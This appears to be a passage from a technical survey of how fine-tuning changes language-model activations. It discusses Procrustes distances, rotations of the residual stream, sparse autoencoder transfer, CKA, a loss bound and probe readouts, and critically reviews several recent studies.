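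These arguments don't cover a rotation that the next weights don't undo. Such a rotation changes the outputs, so gradient descent can produce it, but the Procrustes distance at the layer where it happens would still be zero.

### Networks with different random starts

Random initialisation usually has no preferred orientation, so if two networks start from different random weights, every rotation between their residual streams is equally likely at first. Plain gradient descent would not align the two streams later.

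*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a LessWrong post about the cross-network experiments mentioned in the first section, reports results for nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ only in their random seed. It measures explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that a sparse autoencoder reproduces. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, a constant guess at the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. An autoencoder trained on one network had a mean score between −2.11 and 0.75 on the others, depending on the layer. After a Procrustes rotation, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

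The fitted rotations looked random. The distance ‖Q − I‖ between a fitted rotation Q and the identity I averaged 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions gives about √(2 · 512) = 32. The eigenvalues of the fitted rotations also had the distribution expected of random rotations. This evidence is inconclusive because the data barely determine the rotation in directions where the activations hardly vary, so the fit can look random there.

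Another result in the post makes the recovery harder to interpret. Artificial Gaussian activations with the right mean and covariance had an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, although they contained no information about any particular input. A high score therefore seems to require only the right mean and covariance, and doesn't show that the two networks arrange their inputs in the same way.

The post also reports that the decoder directions of different networks' autoencoders matched closely, with a mean best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, which would turn the decoder's directions as well as the encoder's. In 512 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 16,384 others has a cosine of only about 0.2. The decoders may match because the autoencoders all started from the same random directions and many of those barely moved.

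### Which measurements can detect a rotation?

Most measurements used in studies of fine-tuning respond to more than one kind of change. Besides rotating or rearranging activations, fine-tuning can add the same offset to all of them, which leaves the distances between different inputs' activations unchanged.

| Measurement | Rotation | Same offset for all inputs | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
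| Cosine between an input's old and new activation | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Autoencoder codes or reconstruction error | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Mean activation | Can change | Changes | Can change |
| Cosines between different inputs | No change | Can change | Can change |
| CKA | No change | No change | Falls |

### Activations and autoencoder codes

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same held-out examples. It compared the models' raw activations and also the autoencoder's codes, which are the strengths of the features the autoencoder finds in an activation. The table shows the average cosines between the original and fine-tuned models at the end of training.

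| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Codes, layer 7 | Codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relations between sentences | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16°, so fine-tuning did not rotate the whole space at random, which would have turned most activations by about 90°. But the study did not centre the activations, and activations often share a large component. Suppose that component made up 96% of each activation's squared length and stayed fixed. The other 4%, which contains all the differences between inputs, could turn by 90° and the cosine would still be 0.96.

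The codes changed more than the activations partly because the encoder sets a feature to zero unless its score passes a threshold. A small change in the activations, whether or not it is a rotation, can therefore switch features on or off.

After subtracting the average change, the study also found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, compared with 17% to 33% at layer 22. This could mean that fine-tuning strengthened one feature at layer 7, but slightly tilting the direction with the most variance would also produce a change mainly along one direction.

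### Why base-model dictionaries still work

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that a base model's autoencoder usually works well on the chat model trained from it. The paper tested six model pairs from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families at three depths. Switching from web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model's activations to the chat model's added only another 2–3%.

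This result is very different from the failure between random seeds. It is good evidence against a large rotation but weaker evidence against a small one. If Gaussian noise with the right covariance can score well, a successful transfer mainly shows that fine-tuning preserved the rough shape and orientation of the activation cloud. Of the four distances, this is evidence that B is small, but not that P is small.

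Galichin and colleagues tested an earlier explanation for this transfer, that the two models' activations are very similar. They used only the tokens for which the cosine similarity between the base and chat activations was below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these tokens, the autoencoder's squared error for the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. The two activations shared only 10% to 50% of their active features.

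They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones. A moderate rotation could also explain the low overlap, because it would move activations from some dictionary directions to others. One could test this by rotating the chat activations back with a fitted rotation and checking whether the original features become active again. If they did, the change in features would be partly an effect of the coordinates.

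### Constant offsets

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject changes activations even on unrelated text (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they ran 10,000 unrelated texts through the versions before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activation at each of the first five positions. This average keeps only the part of the change that is common across texts.

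The average change in activations revealed the subject of the training data. For a model trained on false facts about baking, converting this change into words gave terms such as "Cake" and "Culinary". Adding the change to the activations during generation made the model's text more like its training data. In one test, mixing the training data with an equal amount of ordinary text removed this trace of the subject, which suggests that the trace came from overfitting to a single subject.

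A rotation Q can also shift the average activation, from m to mQ, so a shift alone doesn't rule out a rotation. But an arbitrary rotation would be unlikely to move the average towards baking in particular, so an offset that depends on the training data is a more natural explanation.

Averaging the change in activations over the texts leaves only the offset, the vector added to every activation, so the average gives no information about the rest of the change. Centring removes the offset and keeps the rest. Without centring, the offset can make other measurements misleading, because adding the same vector to every activation changes the activations' directions and can look like a rotation.

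### Changes in the arrangement of inputs

Measurements between different inputs give clearer evidence. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. It then examined the model's activations for real places that were not in the training data.

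In every version of the experiment, the average cosine between the old and new activations of these places fell by about 0.05 in the first epoch, while the model learned the format of the questions. The cosine then stopped falling when the invented names were random codes, but when they were realistic, the total drop reached about 0.11 and the model forgot more facts about real places.

The cosines between different real places changed by 0.07 on average with realistic names. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version, the change was only 0.02. A pure rotation leaves these cosines unchanged, so it can't explain the result. The researchers conclude that the representations reorganised relative to one another.

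However, the study did not centre the activations, so part of the change could come from a shared offset. In the four-input example, adding (3, 3) to every activation raises the cosine between (2, 1) and (1, 2) from 0.80 to 0.98 without changing any distance between inputs.

The result also doesn't show that the rotation was small. For activations of length 1, the cosine between two inputs can change by at most the sum of the two inputs' remaining distances after the best rotation. An average change of 0.07 therefore requires an average remaining distance of at least 0.035. The drop of 0.11 in the other cosine corresponds to a root-mean-square movement of about 0.47. A rotation could therefore explain more than 99% of the squared movement, but only if the remaining movement changed the cosines as much as possible, which is unlikely.

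A shared offset could also have affected Raju's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models in the previous section, because Raju rescaled each activation to length 1 before computing the scores. In the Llama family, CKA fell by 6.5% and the correlation between the two models' rankings of distances fell by 34%.

### Directions that turn without a rotation

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. Probes trained separately on the two models for the same distinction differed more in direction in the middle and late layers than in the early ones, and individual activations also moved most there. A change in probe direction does not by itself show that the representation rotated.

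Stretching the activations can turn a probe's direction too. In the four-input example, the line between the average harmless and the average harmful request runs along (1, −1). Doubling the first coordinate, which is a pure stretch, changes it to (2, −1), a turn of 18°. Tsatsos's finding that the direction between safe and unsafe prompts moved by 17° to 35° therefore doesn't establish that the whole representation rotated by that much.

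### Rotations of weight matrices

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) is about rotation of the singular vectors of weight matrices, rather than rotation of activations. A weight matrix maps each input singular vector to a paired output singular vector, scaled by a singular value. Fine-tuning can turn these vectors without rotating the activations that the matrix takes as input. In the linear network, changing the next layer's weights from (3, 1) to (1, 3) turns their singular direction by 53° but leaves the hidden activations unchanged.

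The method adds a penalty to the training objective for each weight matrix:

‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖².

Here W₀ is the original matrix, and the columns of U and V are its leading singular vectors, 768 pairs by default. The term penalizes changes in the singular values as well as rotation. It would generally also discourage a compensated rotation of the residual stream, even though such a rotation would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

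The penalty had a modest benefit. Training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics lowered its average score on six other benchmarks from 47.3 to 41.1 without the penalty and to 42.8 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty made almost no difference to this average. The study also found that the penalty kept the mean activations closer to those of the original model, but this doesn't show whether the centred activations rotated.

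In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) compared the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with those of an instruction-tuned version and a version trained on long chains of reasoning. In each weight matrix, the input and output singular vectors had rotated by almost the same orthogonal matrix, and the main singular values had all changed by nearly the same factor. He and Cao believe this shared rotation encodes what the models learned in further training.

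A compensated rotation of the residual stream would turn only the input directions of a matrix that reads the stream, and only the output directions of a matrix that writes to it. Instead, He and Cao found that the input and output directions turned together.

Almost any small update could produce that pattern if the singular values are close together. For example, in a 2×2 matrix with 10 and 10.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing one of the zeros to 0.01 turns the left and right singular vectors by about 22.5°, and the two angles differ by only 0.03°. Large weight matrices have many nearly equal singular values, so the shared turn may result from how singular vectors respond to small changes. Adding random noise of the same size as the fine-tuning update to the base weights would show how much of the pattern this explains.

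### Fitted rotations

The most direct evidence would be the share of the movement that a rotation explains, 1 − P²/D², measured on texts not used to fit the rotation. No study appears to report this share for a base language model and its fine-tuned version. Of the studies described earlier, *PEFT-Arena* and Dingeto's come closest.

McCann fitted a rotation between two checkpoints of one Pythia-70m training run, steps 3,000 and 143,000. At layer 3, an autoencoder scored 0.907 on its own checkpoint and −0.86 on the other. Rotating the activations raised the second score to 0.73, which recovers 90% of the drop.

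This rotation was much smaller than the rotations between random seeds. Its distance from the identity was 16.81, so the average cosine between a direction and its rotated copy was about 0.72. If every direction had turned by the same angle, it would be about 44°.

The result suggests that one training run can rotate a representation substantially. But it covers almost all of pretraining, when the weights change far more than they usually do in fine-tuning. It also comes from one layer of one model, and McCann describes it as the most doubtful part of the work. A high reconstruction score again depends mainly on the shape and orientation of the cloud, so the 90% does not measure the share of squared movement that a rotation explains.

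If the models' weights are public, researchers could also run a check that requires no texts. A compensated rotation of the residual stream must also rotate the embedding matrix, so they could find the best rotation between the embedding matrices of the base and fine-tuned models and compare it with the rotation fitted to the activations. If the activations have rotated but the embeddings hardly have, the rest of the network can't have fully compensated for the rotation.

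## Does a larger distance mean that behaviour has changed?

A larger distance allows a larger change in behaviour, but it doesn't mean that one has happened. At a language model's last layer, a proven bound limits how much the loss can change when the activations move by a given amount, but a large movement doesn't guarantee that the loss will change. In one set of fine-tuning experiments, the activations moved by almost the same amount on two benchmarks, but the loss changed 46 times as much on one as on the other.

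### From moved activations to a change in loss

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. This probability depends on the last activation h only through the scores hW, where the output head W has one column wⱼ for each token j. Lin and Sun use this fact to derive PRISM, an upper bound on the gap between two models' average losses.

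Let h and k be the base and fine-tuned models' activations for the same input, and let W₁ and W₂ be their respective output heads. For any rotation Q, define an intermediate model that applies the base head W₁ to the rotated fine-tuned activation kQ. The loss gap between the base and fine-tuned models is at most the sum of the gap between the base and intermediate models and the gap between the intermediate and fine-tuned models.

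The base and intermediate models differ only in the activation. If the model gives token j the probability pⱼ, and w* is the correct token's column, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

Σ pⱼ(wⱼ − w*),

where the sum runs over the incorrect tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the gradient is no longer than κ, the largest distance between any two columns of W₁. Moving an activation therefore changes its loss by at most κ times the distance moved. An average distance can't exceed the root-mean-square distance, so this gap is at most κ‖X − YQ‖/√n.

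The intermediate and fine-tuned models differ only in the head. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores has length at most √2, so their losses differ by at most √2 times the root-mean-square difference between the scores kQW₁ and kW₂.

Splitting ‖X − YQ‖ into scale and shape, as in the earlier section on normalised Bures similarity, gives the full bound:

loss gap ≤ κ√((r − s)² + 2rs(1 − Ω)) + √2 ‖S^½(QW₁ − W₂)‖.

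Here r and s are the root-mean-square lengths of the activations, Ω = tr(XᵀYQ)/(‖X‖‖Y‖) is the cosine between X and YQ, and S = YᵀY/n. Because of S, a change in the head matters only in directions that the activations use. X and Y are not centred, because adding the same offset to every activation can change the model's predictions.

### The bound with the best rotation

Without a rotation, the last term vanishes if fine-tuning leaves the head frozen. The bound is then simply κ times the uncentred raw displacement.

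The best rotation raises Ω to ‖XᵀY‖₊/(‖X‖‖Y‖). By the duality theorem, the numerator is the trace term in the Bures-Wasserstein distance between the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, so

Ω = tr (K^½LK^½)^½ / √(tr K · tr L).

This is the normalised Bures similarity of the uncentred Gram matrices. The activation term in the bound becomes κ times the Bures-Wasserstein distance between K/n and L/n, which equals the uncentred Procrustes distance.

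The same rotation also appears in the head term. With a frozen head W, that term becomes √2‖S^½(QW − W)‖, which is generally positive. If fine-tuning only rotates the activations and the head does not compensate, the activation term is zero and the head term alone bounds the change in loss. A small Procrustes distance therefore does not by itself guarantee a small change in loss.

A distance B of zero between feature covariances does not guarantee that behaviour is unchanged either. In the linear network from the first section, swapping the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) swaps the outputs 7 and 5 but leaves B at zero.

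### How well does the bound track the loss?

Lin and Sun tested the bound on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with five benchmarks. The average rank correlation between the bound and the measured loss gap was 0.875 for quantised versions of the two models and 0.831 for Llama checkpoints during LoRA fine-tuning.

The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the checkpoints come from successive steps of the same fine-tuning runs, and both displacement and forgetting tend to grow during training. The number of training steps might rank the checkpoints about as well as displacement does, so it would be a useful baseline. Similarly, storing weights with fewer bits tends to increase both displacement and the loss gap.

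The bound is a very loose estimate of the loss gap. The table shows the results for Llama on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Version of the model | Bound | Measured loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Different 16-bit number format | 6.1 | 0.0017 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 23.0 | 0.0002 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 98.1 | 0.036 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 267.7 | 0.366 |

A model that guessed uniformly among Llama's 128,256 tokens would have a loss of 11.8, so a bound of 23 rules out almost nothing. The bound is this loose even though it uses a κ of 2.61 for Llama, and the standard constant would be 51 times larger. Lin and Sun identify two main causes. The proof assumes the worst possible sensitivity for every token, although the loss hardly responds to small movements when the model is confident and correct. It also adds up the sizes of the loss changes on different tokens, whereas increases and decreases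 partly cancel in the average.

Allowing the best rotation made little difference to the ranking of quantised models. The average correlation rose from 0.875 to 0.906 for the full bound, and from 0.890 to 0.898 for the shape similarity alone. CKA reached 0.899. With ten combinations of model and benchmark, these differences are too small to distinguish from noise. The comparison doesn't cover fine-tuned models, so it can't show whether ignoring rotation would help predict forgetting.

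The forward pass that gives the activations also gives the loss, so on a large sample there is no need to predict the loss gap. The bound is more useful on small samples. With eight texts per benchmark, the bound with the best rotation ranked Llama's quantised versions with a correlation of 0.932 to the loss gap on 512 texts. The loss gap measured on the same eight texts reached only 0.795, and needed 128 texts to do as well. Using only eight texts would bias the Procrustes distance, but if the bias is similar for every quantised version, their order may not change.

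### Equal movement, unequal forgetting

The fine-tuning results show more directly that displacement and loss are only loosely connected. Lin and Sun fine-tuned Llama on TruthfulQA and, separately, on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, then measured how much the loss changed on other benchmarks. They repeated both runs with a penalty of 1 − Ω, computed on 32 reference texts without a rotation. The head was frozen, so the bound is proportional to the raw displacement.

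| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Bound | Loss change | Bound, with penalty | Loss change, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | ARC (school science) | 148 | 0.03 | 133 | 0.02 |
| TruthfulQA | MMLU | 123 | 0.13 | 110 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | SQuAD (reading) | 143 | 1.34 | 117 | 1.05 |
| TruthfulQA | TriviaQA (trivia) | 261 | 2.58 | 224 | 2.12 |
| BBQ | ARC | 174 | 0.08 | 78 | 0.15 |
| BBQ | MMLU | 180 | 0.35 | 80 | 0.50 |
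| BBQ | SQuAD | 137 | 0.26 | 89 | 0.29 |
| BBQ | TriviaQA | 77 | 0.14 | 35 | 0.02 |

The table leaves out the fifth benchmark, the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Its bound was 0.7 after fine-tuning on BBQ, compared with 5.0 after only a change of 16-bit format. 300 steps of fine-tuning seem unlikely to move the activations less than rounding does, so the GSM8K measurements may contain an error.

In all four cases without the penalty, the run with the larger bound on a given benchmark also had the larger loss change. But the bound can't be compared across benchmarks. In the TruthfulQA run, the activations moved slightly further on ARC than on SQuAD, but the loss changed 46 times less on ARC.

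The penalty tests whether reducing the movement also reduces forgetting. It did after fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, where the average loss change over all five benchmarks fell from 0.84 to 0.68. Training on the same 32 texts as ordinary examples lowered it only to 0.76. After fine-tuning on BBQ, the penalty more than halved the bound on ARC and MMLU, but the loss change on both went up.

Average loss can change only slightly even when behaviour changes, because increases in the probability of some correct answers can offset decreases in others. This could explain some of the apparent mismatch on ARC.

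### Why the direction of movement matters

To first order, moving an activation from h to k changes the loss by the dot product of k − h with the loss gradient at h, so only movement along the gradient affects the loss. The distances in the earlier sections weight squared movement equally in every direction, so they don't account for how strongly the later layers respond to movement in each direction.

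Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.01, and the next layer's weights are (0, 50), so the output depends only on the second coordinate. The table compares two changes to the activations.

| Change | Squared distance (D², B², P² and E²) | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Double the first coordinate | 100 | 0 |
| Halve the second coordinate | 0.0025 | 6.25 |

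The first change has no effect on the output, but all four distances are 200 times larger for it than for the second change, which halves every output. Dividing by the total variance wouldn't help, since it would shrink the distances for both changes by the same factor.

Variance measures how much activations along a direction differ between inputs, and the next weights determine how much those differences affect the output. Large weights can amplify a direction with little variance. A change along a direction with a lot of variance may have no effect, either because the weights remove it or because it adds the same amount to every token's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

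At the last layer, we can account for this by multiplying the movement by the output head and measuring (k − h)W instead of k − h. This is the change in the scores, or logits, discussed in an earlier section. The blocks that follow an earlier layer are nonlinear, so no single matrix describes how movement at that layer affects the output, and the gradient gives only a local approximation.

### What the Procrustes distance implies for probes

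Behaviour can also mean what a linear probe can read from the activations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) connect this to the Procrustes distance in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*.

They consider a target z that assigns a number to each of the n inputs. From the centred activations X, a linear readout Xw tries to match the target, with a penalty of strength b on large weights. In the simplest version, the best readout is Kz, where K = XXᵀ/(nb). The same procedure applied to the other network's activations Y gives Lz, with L = YYᵀ/(nb). If the entries of z are random, uncorrelated and of variance 1, the mean squared difference between the two readouts is

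E‖Kz − Lz‖² = ‖K − L‖².

The next step relates this to the Procrustes distance. Let p be the Procrustes distance after dividing the activations by √(nb), which makes p² the squared Bures-Wasserstein distance between K and L. Let t = tr K + tr L. An extension of the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequality, which also underlies Krishnagopal's bound in an earlier section, limits the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of K − L:

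p² ≤ ‖K − L‖₊ ≤ √(2tp² − p⁴).

Squaring this and dividing by the participation ratio R = ‖K − L‖₊²/‖K − L‖² gives the result:

p⁴/R ≤ E‖Kz − Lz‖² ≤ (2tp² − p⁴)/R.

R is roughly the number of directions over which the difference between the Gram matrices is spread. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average, but a large one guarantees a large average difference between them only if R is small, because a change spread over many directions has little effect on the average readout.

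For example, if both Gram matrices have trace 1, p = 0.1, and the participation ratio is 50 for each matrix and for their difference, then the mean squared difference between the readouts is between 0.01% and 4% of their mean squared size. The same Procrustes distance is therefore consistent with average effects that differ by up to a factor of 400.

An average over random targets can also hide the loss of the one distinction a researcher cares about. In the four-input example, merging the inputs makes harmful and harmless requests identical. With b equal to the original total variance of 5, the readout for the harmful label before the merge is 0.1 for harmful requests and −0.1 for harmless ones. After the merge, it is zero for both. Yet the mean squared difference over random targets is only 1.2% of the original mean squared readout.

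This simple readout depends on the variance of the activations. Ridge regression, a more common way to fit a probe, partly compensates for low variance by using larger weights. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, the same merge changes the average readout by 42%. The guarantee from Harvey and colleagues still holds, but it applies to the Procrustes distance between rescaled activations rather than the ordinary Procrustes distance. The rescaling multiplies X by (XᵀX/n + 0.1·I)^−½ and Y by the matching matrix computed from Y.

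### Does the Procrustes distance raise false alarms?

In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed a benchmark in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that tests whether a measure responds to changes in behaviour and ignores other changes. They varied networks in several ways, such as using new random seeds or deleting principal components, and checked whether each measure tracked functional differences such as probe accuracy. CKA and canonical correlation analysis had different weaknesses. The Procrustes distance did surprisingly well, but in some settings every measure failed.

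Raju reaches a less favourable conclusion about the Procrustes distance. In one experiment, Raju added LoRA-style perturbations of various sizes to language models and looked at cases where accuracy on a sentiment task fell by less than one percentage point. The Procrustes distance raised an alarm in 44% of these cases, compared with 7.3% for both CKA and Shesha, Raju's own measure. A figure caption in the same paper gives 38.7% and 6.5% instead, for 124 observations, but the ratio is about six in both versions.

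The ratio depends on the cut-off at which each measure raises an alarm. Raju uses a cut-off of 5% drift for early warnings and seems to use the same one here, but the measures have different scales. The table shows their values when Raju added random noise to 26 sentence-embedding models.

| Noise level | Loss of accuracy | Procrustes | CKA drift | Shesha drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.076 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
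| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.054 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.315 | 0.171 | 0.208 |

Doubling the noise roughly doubles the Procrustes value but multiplies the other two by about four, as expected if Procrustes behaves like a distance and the others like squared distances. A 5% cut-off therefore triggers the Procrustes alarm at a much lower noise level than the others. With a 15% cut-off, the Procrustes alarm would trigger at about the same noise level as the Shesha alarm does at 5%.

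The difference almost disappears when the methods are compared without fixing a threshold. On the LoRA perturbations, the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for chance, was 0.988 for Procrustes, 0.990 for Shesha and 0.987 for CKA. At a false alarm rate of 5%, Shesha detected 90.2% of the real problems and Procrustes 85.4%. Shesha's advantage is therefore small, and the 44% mostly reflects a badly placed threshold.

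Raju attributes the false alarms to small changes in many low-variance directions, which add up in the Procrustes distance but hardly affect CKA. This is plausible, though the same sensitivity also helps to detect the loss of a useful distinction along such a direction. We can't tell from a sentiment test whether such a loss has affected some other ability, so a "false" alarm here means only that one task was unaffected.

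### More drift with less forgetting

*DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) describes a training method that can increase drift while reducing forgetting. It applies to masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. During fine-tuning, the model also learns to predict its internal summary of a heavily masked text from its summary of a lightly masked version of the same text.

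Nam measured drift as one minus the cosine between the base and fine-tuned activations, averaged over each text. When Nam fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, the extra objective produced 1.36 to 3.60 times as much drift as ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the settings. On the three tasks where Nam measured forgetting by the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, forgetting was 43% to 58% lower with the extra objective.

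The evidence that drift can be separated from forgetting is weaker than these figures suggest. On the other two tasks, writing regular expressions and Python code, drift was about the same with both methods. The ratio of 3.60 comes from a single run with gentle settings, under which neither method caused any forgetting. Drift also still predicted forgetting within each method. Over ten runs, the correlation was 0.94 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 for the new objective, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

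The results suggest that how much a model forgets for a given drift depends on how it was trained. A threshold calibrated on one fine-tuning method may therefore be wrong for another. Since the drift measure is an uncentred cosine, part of the extra drift could be a rotation or a shared offset.

### Are the layers that change most the ones that matter?

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared how much fine-tuning changed each layer with that layer's causal importance. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured change by comparing attention patterns and activations before and after fine-tuning, and by testing how well each layer's activations predicted the answer.

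Li and colleagues measured importance with edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for the correct answer would fall if the signal along one internal connection came from a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. They kept the 400 most important connections for each task. As a check, they actually replaced the signals along those connections, which damaged performance much more than replacing the same number of random ones.

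The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, but these were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. In the direct comparison, activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance.

This is good evidence against using the layer with the largest distance to locate the cause of a change in behaviour. But the attribution scores show which parts the fine-tuned model uses, not how much the change at each layer contributed to the new behaviour. A part can be essential both before and after fine-tuning without changing. Changes also accumulate in the residual stream, so a large distance in a late layer may come from changes in much earlier layers.

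A more direct test would be to insert the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer into the base model and measure how the output changes. Repeating this with the activations rotated back by the best-fitting Q would show whether the rotation accounts for the effect. The intermediate model in the proof of the PRISM bound does this at the last layer, by applying the base model's head to kQ.
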